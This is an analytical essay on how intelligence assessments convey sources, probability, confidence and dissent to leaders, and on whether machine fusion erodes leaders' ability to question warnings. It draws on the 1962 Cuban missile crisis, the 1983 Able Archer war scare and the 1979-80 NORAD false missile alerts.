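# Machine-fused intelligence and leaders' ability to question it

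## How assessments show their sources, confidence and dissent

An intelligence assessment is a finished judgement that analysts write for a decision-maker (the principal). Analysts might judge, for example, that a country is likely to test a missile this month or that a government will probably survive the winter. The raw reports behind the assessment may include an agent's account of a conversation, an intercepted telephone call or a satellite photograph, and the principal seldom has time to read them. To question the judgement, the principal needs to know where the information came from, how sure the analysts are and who disagrees with them.

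Software now does part of the work of merging data from several sources into one output. This machine fusion ranges from radar displays to language models that draft summaries. One worry is that the merged output leaves leaders nothing to question, and that leaders who cannot question a warning are more likely to escalate in response. Judging that worry requires some knowledge of what human analysts pass on to leaders and how much they have always left out.

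### One report's path to a president

*How The IC Works*, the American government's public guide, divides intelligence work into planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. The IC is the Intelligence Community, the country's 18 intelligence organisations. An invented report shows what information is lost during this process. A driver in a foreign missile brigade tells a CIA officer that mobile launchers left their garrison on Tuesday night.

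At that moment the officer knows the driver's name, what the agency pays him, how nervous he seemed, and whether he saw the launchers or heard about them from a friend. Processing turns the conversation into a written report that analysts can use. To protect the driver, the report leaves out his name and most of what would identify him, and refers to him with a phrase such as "a source with direct access".

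Information about sources can be lost before an assessment reaches analysts, let alone leaders. Until a policy change after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the CIA routinely withheld details about its agents from its own analysts. An internal CIA review found several occasions when analysts believed that multiple sources had confirmed Iraqi weapons data that had come from only one, according to press reports summarised by OODA Loop, a security news site. This error is usually called circular reporting. Information from one source reaches an analyst by several routes and is counted as coming from several sources. Information about a source's possible motives could also be lost. Officials told Douglas Jehl of the New York Times that not disclosing a source's connection to an exile organisation was "standard practice", even though some of these organisations were promoting an American invasion.

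All-source analysts, who draw on every kind of collection, next compare the driver's report with images and intercepts and judge that the brigade is likely preparing to fire. They leave out reports that seem irrelevant, and they can leave out their reasoning too. In *First Callers*, Treverton's (2013) history of the President's Daily Brief under three presidents, Joshua Bolten, chief of staff to George W. Bush, complains that papers sometimes went from one small piece of evidence to a large conclusion without the intermediate steps, "maybe for purposes of brevity".

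The Daily Brief is a short book of the day's most important intelligence, and producing it shortens analysts' judgements further. In the mid-1990s, by Treverton's account, the staff chose topics in the morning, had a draft by eight in the evening and edited through the night so that briefers could set out at about six in the morning. The book covered the whole world in roughly a dozen pages, and editors, not analysts, wrote the headlines. The WMD Commission, which investigated the intelligence failures over Iraqi weapons, saw only a limited selection of these briefs but found that they often gave no sign that their judgements were uncertain.

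Some of the lost material can return in the briefing that follows. Robert Gates, deputy national security adviser to George H. W. Bush, recalled asking the briefers questions like "Do you have any evidence for that?" before they saw the president. A briefer who could not answer went back to the agency and brought a reply later that day or the next morning. The driver's motives, for example, were left out of the written assessment, but someone at headquarters still knew them.

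### What American analysts must disclose

After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken judgements on Iraq, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, set common rules for analysis. The main one is Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. In its current form, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), it contains nine "tradecraft standards", under which analysts must:

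1. describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in major judgements;
3. distinguish intelligence from assumptions and judgements;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. show relevance to the customer and address implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain changes in judgements, or their consistency;
8. make accurate judgements;
9. use visual information where appropriate.

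The standard on sources covers anything that affects their quality, including how old the information is, whether an adversary might have planted it, and a human source's access, motive, bias and expertise. In the example, the reader should learn that the claim comes from a driver who watched the launchers leave and is paid for his reports.

Under the standard on uncertainty, analysts state how likely an event is and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for that estimate. They should also explain why they are uncertain and, where appropriate, which new observations would increase or reduce their uncertainty.

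ODNI defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument. Analysts should state an assumption openly when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and should explain what follows if it is wrong. Suppose the judgement about the brigade assumes that launchers leave garrison only to exercise or to fire. If the garrison flooded last week, the launchers may have left to escape the water, and the judgement would have little support.

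Analysis of alternatives systematically compares hypotheses. It matters most when uncertainty is large or when an improbable event would have grave results. The launchers might be on exercise, preparing to strike, or hiding because their own commanders fear an attack. The last two can look much the same from above but call for nearly opposite responses.

Dissent, meaning a recorded disagreement by an agency or analyst with the main judgement, has no standard of its own. The duty to report it is in the final sentence of the seventh standard, where ODNI tells analysts to bring significant differences, such as those between two agencies, to the customer's attention. This protection is fairly weak, because someone must first voice a difference and someone must decide that it is significant. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that American analysts are now learning to stay silent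 because of firings and revoked security clearances, a loss of dissent that software did not cause.

A companion directive, ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, governs how assessments cite their sources. Its basic device is a numbered endnote wherever a judgement, an alternative or a confidence level depends on a source. The endnote gives the originator, the date and a label that lets a cleared reader find the original report. It should cite the most original usable source, which helps guard against circular reporting because readers can see when two reports come from the same person.

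Analysts add a source descriptor, a short account of what makes the source more or less credible. For intelligence sources, they must take it from the source report, and if they change it substantially, they must note the change and explain it. ODNI strongly encourages, but does not require, a source summary statement, in which analysts assess the sources as a whole and say which ones matter most to the key judgements and where they corroborate or contradict each other.

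The exceptions to the sourcing rules matter in a crisis. If an assessment is too urgent to source fully, an agency may send it out without full sourcing and reissue a complete version up to 30 days later. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days, so a similar crisis could end before the complete version arrived. Agencies also alter sourcing, or remove it if necessary, in copies sanitised for readers with lower clearances.

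### Probability and confidence

American analysts express likelihood using two parallel sets of seven terms, with each term matched to a percentage range. British analysts have their own scale, the Probability Yardstick, which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| American terms | American range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
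| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% |
| Likely / probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
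| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% |

The American and British scales are similar but not interchangeable. The American ranges touch, while the British ones leave gaps of about five points, perhaps because nobody can reliably tell 36% from 39%. The scales differ more in the middle rows, where an event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. A leader who hears "realistic possibility" may well feel more pressure to act. The UK government prefers words to numbers, arguing that most judgements do not rest on quantitative data and that a bare figure would therefore look too precise.

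Analytic confidence describes how well founded a probability estimate is. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low after weighing the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They also state in writing what remains uncertain, what effect that has and, where appropriate, how they could become more confident. American analysts may base confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement and on their grasp of the topic, but ICD 203 does not define confidence levels.

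Analysts might write that "the brigade is likely preparing to fire", with "likely" meaning 65%. They could make that same judgment with low or high confidence, and the principal's position would be very different in each case. In the low-confidence case, the judgment rests entirely on the driver, and cloud has hidden the area for a week. In the high-confidence case, analysts have clear images, intercepts and a ten-year record in which the brigade fired about two-thirds of the times it behaved this way.

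When confidence is low, the principal can learn a lot by waiting. Suppose tomorrow's satellite pass would raise today's 65% estimate to 90% if it showed launchers in firing positions and cut it to 20% if it did not. These figures imply about a 64% chance that the pass will show them, since 0.64 × 90 + 0.36 × 20 is about 65. When confidence is high, another picture would hardly shift the estimate, because the remaining uncertainty is mostly about the adversary's own decision.

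A principal who hears only "likely" cannot tell which situation this is. ODNI therefore bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, where readers tend to blend them. A machine score, the number between 0 and 1 that a model attaches to its output, can also mislead. It looks like a probability, and people easily read it as confidence, but it may be neither.

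### Three kinds of machine fusion

Sensor and track fusion is the oldest kind. Software receives detections from radars, cameras and radio receivers, decides which ones belong to the same object, and averages their positions into a single track on a map, giving more weight to the more precise sensors. If two independent sensors each have a typical error of 100 metres, the combined error falls to about 71 metres. But if both have the same fault, or if one is passing on the other's data (a form of circular reporting), the true error is still 100 metres while the display implies 71. The viewer sees one moving symbol, with no sign of which sensors contributed, which detections the software rejected or how close it came to merging two different vehicles into one track.

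Record-matching software compares names, addresses, telephone numbers and coordinates across separate files, scores how similar the entries are, and links those above a threshold into one entry for a person or place. Each link is a judgement, but it looks like a fact in the finished database. A reader who opens the file on the brigade's commander may not see that half of it describes another colonel of the same name, that two birth dates conflicted, or that one entry is nine years old.

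A language model that summarizes a stack of reports can make the same mistakes as a hurried human editor, on a larger scale. It can change "possibly" to "is", or leave out the one report that contradicts the other nine. It can also write a sentence that no report supports, or cite a report that does not support the sentence. Human analysts left things out too, as Bolten complained about the missing steps in the Daily Brief, but an analyst can explain an omission the next morning.

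How far the existing standards cover these products is debatable. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, points out that the rules for formatting endnotes are detailed but there is little guidance on digital and visual media, so a polished graphic can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports. This criticism is partly unfair, because ICD 203 requires the analytic content of visuals to meet its other standards, but there is little settled practice for showing a doubtful source on a moving map. Justin Edmondson, an analyst in U.S. naval intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility make it harder for analysts to sustain restraint, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error.

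### The claim, and the case against it

The claim under test is that machine fusion keeps leaders from learning how many independent sources there are and how good they are, hides how well founded a judgement is behind a single score or fluent sentence, and gives one answer where agencies or reports disagreed. The further claim that these losses lead to escalation needs separate evidence, because a leader could lack all three kinds of information and still act cautiously.

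A principal who asks how many sources there are, and learns that the only one is a driver, has grounds to order another satellite pass before raising the alert level. The adversary would see a higher alert and might respond to it. Asking what else could explain the launchers raises the possibility that a frightened commander is hiding them. Condoleezza Rice, George W. Bush's first national security adviser, told Treverton that she wanted the adviser in the room when the president read the Daily Brief, in case he got "spun up" over a minor item.

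A leader's questions can also reinforce a warning. In August 1991 George H. W. Bush read a CIA warning of a likely coup attempt in the Soviet Union and asked Gates whether to take it seriously. Gates said yes and explained why, and the attempt came within days. If missiles really are on their way, a leader's questions may use up the minutes needed for a response.

Sceptics object that most leaders never saw the sources anyway, so software takes nothing away from them. There is good evidence for this. The State Department's Morning Summary, which some officials under Bill Clinton preferred to the Daily Brief, listed no sources for lack of space. For part of Clinton's first year the briefers had no direct access to him, and the CIA could not always tell whether he had read the brief, although Treverton also cites reports that he read it thoroughly. A 1970 memorandum to Henry Kissinger, described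 in the Federation of American Scientists' *An Intimate Look at the President's Daily Brief (1970)*, mentions a "widely shared suspicion" that Richard Nixon never read the CIA's briefs. More sourcing is also not always better. Some officials in Treverton's study feared that the stress on careful citation after Iraq would crowd out the analysts' own expertise.

Other presidents saw a great deal. At a Brookings event (2016), a speaker recalled daily briefs of 30 or 40 pages, including raw reporting attached to the articles. George W. Bush read raw threat reports against Bolten's advice. In his second term he also held nearly a hundred "deep dives", Oval Office sessions in which analysts defended their work and told him what they did not know. These practices may be exceptions, and they depended heavily on one president's habits.

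Leaders can question an assessment without having seen its sources, as long as someone within reach can find them. When assessments were passed up on paper, each step lost information but left a person or file that could be consulted. Software may break that chain if nobody can reconstruct how it reached its output, or improve on it by keeping data lineage, a machine-readable record that links each output to its inputs and processing steps. Being able to trace sources matters more as the briefer's role shrinks. Another contributor to The Cipher Brief describes AI platforms that policymakers already use to explore intelligence directly, without receiving a finished product. In each historical case, then, what the leader read matters less than whether anyone could still have answered the leader's questions, and how quickly.

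## Cuba in 1962 and the war scare of 1983

On the morning of 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers met at the White House to look at photographs of western Cuba. An American U-2 spy plane had taken the pictures two days earlier, and CIA analysts believed they showed Soviet nuclear missiles able to reach the United States. The standoff that followed ended twelve days later, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

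Two men in the room knew the evidence well. Arthur Lundahl ran the National Photographic Interpretation Center, whose specialists examined film from spy planes, and Sidney Graybeal was a CIA missile expert. Kennedy taped the meeting, so their answers survive.

### What Kennedy and McNamara asked

According to the John F. Kennedy Library's official transcript, *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962), Lundahl began with things he could count and measure. He described a launch site and two new encampments, one with at least fourteen canvas-covered trailers, each 67 feet long and 9 feet wide.

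Kennedy asked Lundahl how he knew that this was a medium-range ballistic missile. The transcript is garbled here, but the historian Sheldon Stern gives a clean version in History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)*. Lundahl replied, "The length, sir," and Kennedy asked which part of the picture he meant. Kennedy also asked whether the analysts had seen such an installation before, even in the Soviet Union. Lundahl said they had not, and reminded him that surveillance had stopped after a U-2 was lost in 1960.

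To get a length on the ground, an interpreter multiplies the length on the film by the aircraft's height and divides by the camera's focal length. With a three-foot lens at 70,000 feet, for example, a 67-foot trailer is about 0.9 millimetres long on the negative. Graybeal explained that two Soviet missiles were close to the measured length. One was about 68 feet long and could fly 630 to 700 miles, and the other was 73 feet long and could fly 1,100 miles. Measurement could not settle the range, because the missiles on the trailers might have lacked their nose cones, which would add four or five feet and make the longer-range type fit better.

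Kennedy then asked whether the missile was ready to be fired. Graybeal said no, but he could not say how long it would take to get it ready. Kennedy asked what it had to be fired from, and Graybeal said it needed a stable, hard surface, which could be concrete, asphalt or just packed dirt. The State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16* (1962) notes that air photographs could not confirm that such surfaces were present.

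General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, appears to have pressed the point by asking whether the site could already be operational, although the transcribers were unsure of the speaker. Graybeal could see only one missile in what looked like a launching position, and it was lying flat. Even if the crew had checked the equipment and surveyed the site, they would still need two to three hours to fire it. He did not know whether they had done either.

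Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, asked where the nuclear warheads were. Graybeal said that the analysts had looked very hard and found no sign of them, but that fitting a warhead would take only a couple of hours. McNamara reasoned that the Soviets would never leave warheads on unfenced ground, so the missiles were probably not ready. The photographs showed no fence, but the rest was his inference about Soviet habits. When McNamara asked about a hardened installation near Havana, Lundahl declined to guess. He said atomic energy specialists might be studying it, but "from photos alone I cannot attest to that".

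### Penkovsky's manuals and the two-week estimate

The advisers met again that evening, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked more about the evidence. Naftali and Zelikow transcribe his exchange with General Marshall Carter, the CIA's deputy director, in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. Carter said the missiles matched ones the agency had verified in the Soviet Union. Bundy asked how the agency had verified them. He said he had seen the figures in charts for years, "but I don't know how we know".

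Carter cited Soviet test firings, comparisons with American missiles and "IRONBARK sources". IRONBARK was the codeword for material from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the United States and Britain. Carter added that he would have to bring in the analysts for a full account.

In an interview held by George Washington University, Graybeal later described what each source contributed. U-2 photographs of Soviet test ranges had shown what a launch site looked like. Radio signals from missiles in flight had allowed analysts to work out range and payload. Analysts could not learn from either how long a crew in the field would take to set up a missile, fuel it and spin up its guidance gyroscopes. Penkovsky had supplied the manuals that Soviet units used for this, and the manuals also helped show where units kept their warheads.

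Penkovsky did not reveal the deployment itself. The CIA historian Ben Fischer told SPYSCAPE's *Cuban Missile Crisis* that only a few people at the top in Moscow knew about the Cuban operation. Graybeal recalled becoming suspicious of some of Penkovsky's later reports because the Soviets might have discovered him and started planting information. They arrested him on 22 October and later executed him.

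Carter told the meeting that the whole complex could be operational within two weeks, and a single missile much sooner. He based this estimate partly on a mistaken belief that the missiles used solid fuel and would be ready faster than a type that needed liquid oxygen. He believed this because he had seen no radar and no oxygen equipment. The missiles used storable liquid fuel, and by 26 October the briefers were showing Kennedy the trailers that carried it. Bundy had asked about range, but nobody challenged the reasoning about fuel during the briefing.

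McNamara had also tested the identification. He told the group that he and his experts had spent part of the day trying, and failing, to prove that these were not medium-range missiles. He thought it was still a guess whether they could fly 600, 900 or 1,100 miles. Kennedy, looking at a map that showed the missiles' range, asked whether it was based on the new information. Carter said that the map was older and that its circle marked 1,020 miles, not 1,100.

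The answers indicated that the missiles were probably not ready, so Kennedy could order more flights and hear other options before deciding. But in an excerpt from the morning meeting published by the John F. Kennedy Library, McNamara argued that any air strike had to come before the missiles became operational, because afterwards the Soviets might launch some before they were destroyed. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, doubted that this was the critical point, since any launch would mean general nuclear war anyway. Taylor wanted two or three more days of photography before a strike. Kennedy eventually chose a naval blockade. The briefing helped make that choice possible, although fear for West Berlin and America's allies also weighed against a quick attack.

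### What Washington missed

McNamara may have reasoned correctly about the fence at that site, but he could infer little from it about the rest of Cuba. Soviet warheads had reached the island on 4 October, and American intelligence never detected them, according to *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), a collection from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Some were for tactical weapons, meant for the battlefield. A Soviet commander, Beloborodov, said that using those "would be the beginning of the end". Washington also counted far fewer Soviet troops than the roughly 40,000 who were there. McNamara had told Kennedy that an invasion could begin about seven days after an air strike, and the invading force might have met nuclear weapons that no one had mentioned in the briefing.

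The larger failure came a month before, on 19 September, when the agencies issued their joint judgement in Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, published in part as the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). Analysts wrote that the build-up was mainly to protect Fidel Castro's government, and that the Soviets knew an offensive base might provoke an American attack. They accepted that putting missiles in Cuba would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but judged that doing so would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date".

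John McCone, the director of central intelligence, disagreed. According to cables in the CIA's *Prelude to Crisis*, he wrote from abroad on 10 September that he could not make sense of such expensive air defences. He suggested that the Soviets might be closing Cuba to spy planes so that they could install medium-range missiles unseen. The CIA's Board of National Estimates replied through Carter the next day that other explanations were more reasonable, but that a sudden crackdown on refugees and legal travel would change its assessment. On 12 September Carter reported something close to, though not quite, what the Board had described. Castro had imposed strict censorship, and Western news agencies had lost touch with their correspondents.

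McCone's theory does not appear in the estimate's conclusions. According to *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, senior officials did know that working anti-aircraft missiles might hide later developments in Cuba. On 16 October, Rusk recalled a different idea of McCone's, that Khrushchev might want Americans to learn what it was like to live near medium-range missiles, as the Soviets did.

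Leaders' questions had also reduced the evidence available. On 10 September Rusk and Bundy, worried after recent U-2 incidents near China and the Soviet island of Sakhalin, asked how much the CIA needed flights over Cuba. They agreed to more flights, provided the routes were short and avoided the anti-aircraft missile sites, which McCone suspected were guarding something.

Knowing where a report came from could mislead analysts too. Clark (2021) describes how Soviet intelligence passed accurate details of the deployment to Cuban exile groups because American analysts did not find the groups credible. The analysts dismissed the reports, a few of which were valid. Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, the agency's own post-mortem, also discusses a requirement for photographic corroboration and a later ban on publication. In a draft paragraph released by the National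 Security Archive, the writers argued that the ban prolonged scepticism about missiles "until the eleventh hour".

### The 1983 war scare

In early November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on alert. The American warning system, which had raised false alarms in 1979 and 1980, raised none this time. American intelligence did not learn the extent of the Soviet alert until two weeks after the exercise ended.

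The best public account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The Board, which advises presidents on the agencies' work, read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews. It found that the agencies had produced no national estimate on the scare until May 1984, six months after the exercise. In that estimate and another in August, analysts told President Ronald Reagan they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no "genuine danger" of an imminent clash with America. They wrote that Soviet talk of war was propaganda meant to discredit American policy and encourage the peace movement.

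Propaganda was a reasonable explanation, and the Board accepted that analysts might fairly have ranked it first, but it objected to how sure they sounded. In the same estimate, the analysts admitted having inadequate information on the Soviet leaders' state of mind and not having examined in detail how Moscow saw recent NATO exercises. The phrase "believe strongly" also mixed probability with confidence, which analysts should now keep separate under American rules.

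Much of their case rested on things they had not seen. They pointed to the lack of an alert across all Soviet forces, but did not explain that they had seen no such alert since the Second World War. They also did not specify which defensive steps a frightened Soviet Union would take. In August they expressed high confidence that they could detect preparations for a major war, but conceded that their methods were designed to give at most one or two months' warning. Deep in the May text, they acknowledged that a genuine Soviet fear of attack was "conceivable".

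The national intelligence officer for warning objected to the August draft, but under the procedure he could not comment in the estimate itself. The warning staff's dissenting view had already reached Reagan in June, when William Casey, the director of central intelligence, sent him their memorandum listing Soviet preparations. Moscow had stopped lending soldiers and trucks to the harvest and was converting tractor plants to make tanks. Casey argued that such costly measures were hard to dismiss as bluster. Reagan found the list "really scary", according to his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane. The National Security Archive (2013) quotes Reagan's conclusion that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and his wish to discuss it with the Soviets face to face. McFarlane doubted that the Soviets could fear an American first strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous.

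The Board wanted estimates on such grave matters to set out a few complete explanations, each with its rough probability and the risk to the country of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts had put propaganda at 80% and real fear at 20%. Give needless caution, such as scaling down an exercise, a harm of 1, and frightening an already frightened opponent a harm of 100. Ignoring the fear then has an expected harm of 0.2 × 100, or 20, against 0.8 × 1, or 0.8, for caution. On these invented figures, caution is the better choice even if the chance of real fear is only about 1%. The method's weakness is that a large enough imagined disaster can justify caution however low its probability, so leaders would need to question the harm estimates as well. The Board said it was not asking for more dissenting opinions, which it feared would turn estimates into debates.

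Soviet leaders had a similar problem, part of which involved a computer. The KGB ran a program called VRYAN to measure the balance of power and warn when Soviet strength had fallen far enough to justify striking first. Because its analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority, a measured decline in Soviet strength could look like evidence of danger. American analysts later thought the program's results might have added to the urgency at KGB headquarters. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, described a similar loop in human reporting, in which Moscow ordered its officers to look for signs of attack and their reports reinforced its fears.

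### How great was the danger?

Historians still disagree about whether the danger was real. The National Security Archive treats the Board's review as the strongest evidence that it was, but acknowledges "vehement disagreements" and reports that some call the debate an "echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis". Contemporary evidence supports the sceptics. In a December 1983 analysis described by the National Security Archive, the CIA judged that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a clash soon. In a 1987 estimate, analysts accepted that some Soviet leaders had become more worried but thought that the top leaders, on the whole, did not see a surprise attack as a serious prospect. Also, only part of the Soviet forces was on alert during Able Archer. The Board called its account "plausible" and incomplete, and relied partly on information that came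 to light after 1984.

Evidence of Soviet fear is stronger than evidence that anyone was close to launching an attack. American ignorance also did not lead to escalation. Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and recommended that American forces not raise their own readiness. The Board called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". He might have chosen differently with more information, but it is hard to say how.

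### Questions that worked

The most useful questions in 1962 made the briefers separate what they had seen from what they had worked out. Bundy's question led from the photograph to the missile's length, and from there to test firings and a spy's manuals. A briefer answering it must know every step, including how the agency checked its reference figures and which step is weakest. Carter knew the steps in outline and who could supply the rest. Kennedy's question about the firing surface gave the briefers a condition that someone could look for, in place of a date that nobody could give. To answer that kind of question, a briefer needs to know how the weapon works as well as what is in the picture.

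To answer questions about missing evidence, a briefer has to know where the agency has looked. When Kennedy asked whether the latest flights had covered the whole island, Carter could tell him that cloud had hidden much of the centre and part of the east. In 1984 the equivalent question was what a frightened Soviet Union would do differently, and whether American sensors would detect it. Officials from the National Security Agency and the warning staff later told the Board that the technical systems had not been tuned to detect slow military and economic preparations. A briefer who knew that could have told Reagan that finding few signs of fear was weak evidence that the Soviets were calm.

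## False missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, and again on 3 and 6 June 1980, screens at American command posts showed Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Officers realised within minutes that the warnings were false, largely because the satellites and radars that should have detected an attack showed nothing. Unlike the missing signs of Soviet fear in 1984, this lack of detections was strong evidence that there was no attack, because the warning satellites were designed to detect missile launches.

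The warnings came from NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers merged satellite and radar data, an early kind of machine fusion, and sent the results to three other command posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, the Pentagon's backup centre in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers.

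*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two American senators who investigated the alarms, explained how this system guarded against error. Satellites detected the heat of a burning missile motor, and radars then tracked the missile, so whatever caused a false detection in one kind of sensor was unlikely to cause one in the other. The satellites and Pave Paws, a radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles, also sent their data straight to all four command posts. Officers at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's picture with the data from those sensors. Data from the other radars reached them only through NORAD.

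Officers who saw something doubtful held a missile display conference by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step was a missile attack conference, which included the president and had never been called.

### 9 November 1979

A simulated Soviet attack, meant for testing, got into NORAD's live warning system that day. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, passed it on in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

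By Brown's account, NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the warning was false, and they began the alert procedures. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed sensor readings that would have been impossible in a real mass attack. The satellites were working normally but showed no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars, also working normally, had detected none. A threat assessment conference rejected the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from a different moment.

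Brown credited the direct lines from sensors to command posts. He did not mention anyone telephoning the radar or satellite stations, and officers with a direct feed did not need to.

NORAD had already launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown made this specific denial within two weeks of the event, though he had reason to reassure the president.

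NORAD never established what had happened, although newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Its investigators worked for four months and could not reproduce the failure. In a letter released by the National Security Archive, its commander, James Hartinger, left open whether a person, a computer or both were to blame. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was told there was no money. It later got a separate test facility that cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.

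Carter wrote on Brown's memorandum that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the State Department's *National Security Policy*. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, called the explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and said nobody could work out from it what had happened. Two weeks after the warning, the White House still had no clear account of its origin, although duty officers had been able to question the warning within a minute.

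### 3 and 6 June 1980

The June alarms had a different cause. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

The senators' report and the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, give this sequence for 3 June:

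| Time after first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 (about 2:26 a.m.) | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles |
| 18 seconds | The number rises, and soon reaches 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern radars |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles, then 220 more that have supposedly already landed |
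| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

SAC's officers telephoned NORAD soon after the first display. NORAD's staff saw no missiles, because their screens received data by another route and never showed the false numbers. They also could not see what their equipment was sending out.

Hart and Goldwater write that officers disbelieved the display because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the order expected in an attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, the president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off, according to a fact sheet released by the National Security Archive. The Pacific Command's equivalent took off after NORAD had declared the warning false, and stayed in the air for several hours.

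NORAD then recreated the conditions of 3 June to find the fault. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and a software fix meant to catch it failed. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's 6 and the backup centre's 2,020. SAC's crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. GAO lists this as another threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, and the senators both place it below that level.

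NORAD changed the format of the line-checking messages and added a screen showing what it was sending. It also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a number from a message's contents and attaches it. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the numbers differ. This can catch errors that a chip introduces after the first calculation, but it would not have caught the November test data, which were false before anyone sent them. Records of data lineage can also miss data that were false from the start if nobody checks the first entry.

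SAC's rules changed too. Its duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of missiles. According to a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), SAC would now wait to alert them until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors' direct data supported it.

### Brzezinski's night call

The best-known story from these months comes from Robert Gates, then on the White House staff, who heard it from Brzezinski and published it in 1996. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He asked for confirmation and told Odom to check that SAC was launching its planes. Odom rang back to say that there were 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom rang a third time and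 said that other warning systems showed no launches.

The National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates's explanation that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer fits November, but the hour of the call fits June much better. The figure of 2,200 is also weak evidence for June, because the faulty chip was turning zeros into 2s, although it could not have produced the figure of 250 that way. Odom certainly listened to a conference call on the night of 3 June, and he described the call as "eerie".

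He had himself been alarmed by a warning of a single missile on 3 October 1979. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how it left him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Brzezinski or Gates may have combined several nights into one. June seems more likely to me than November, but only because of the hour, and nothing else about these alarms depends on the month.

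### Why the check worked

Officers could reject the warnings because they had sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment, knew how to read it, and had a few minutes to compare it with the display.

Keeping satellite and radar data separate makes false confirmation less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites and radars each show a false mass attack once in 1,000 days, for unrelated reasons. Both would show one on the same day about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. If all the data go through one computer that fails once in 1,000 days, a false attack that both sensors seem to confirm will appear about once in three years, through a machine form of circular reporting.

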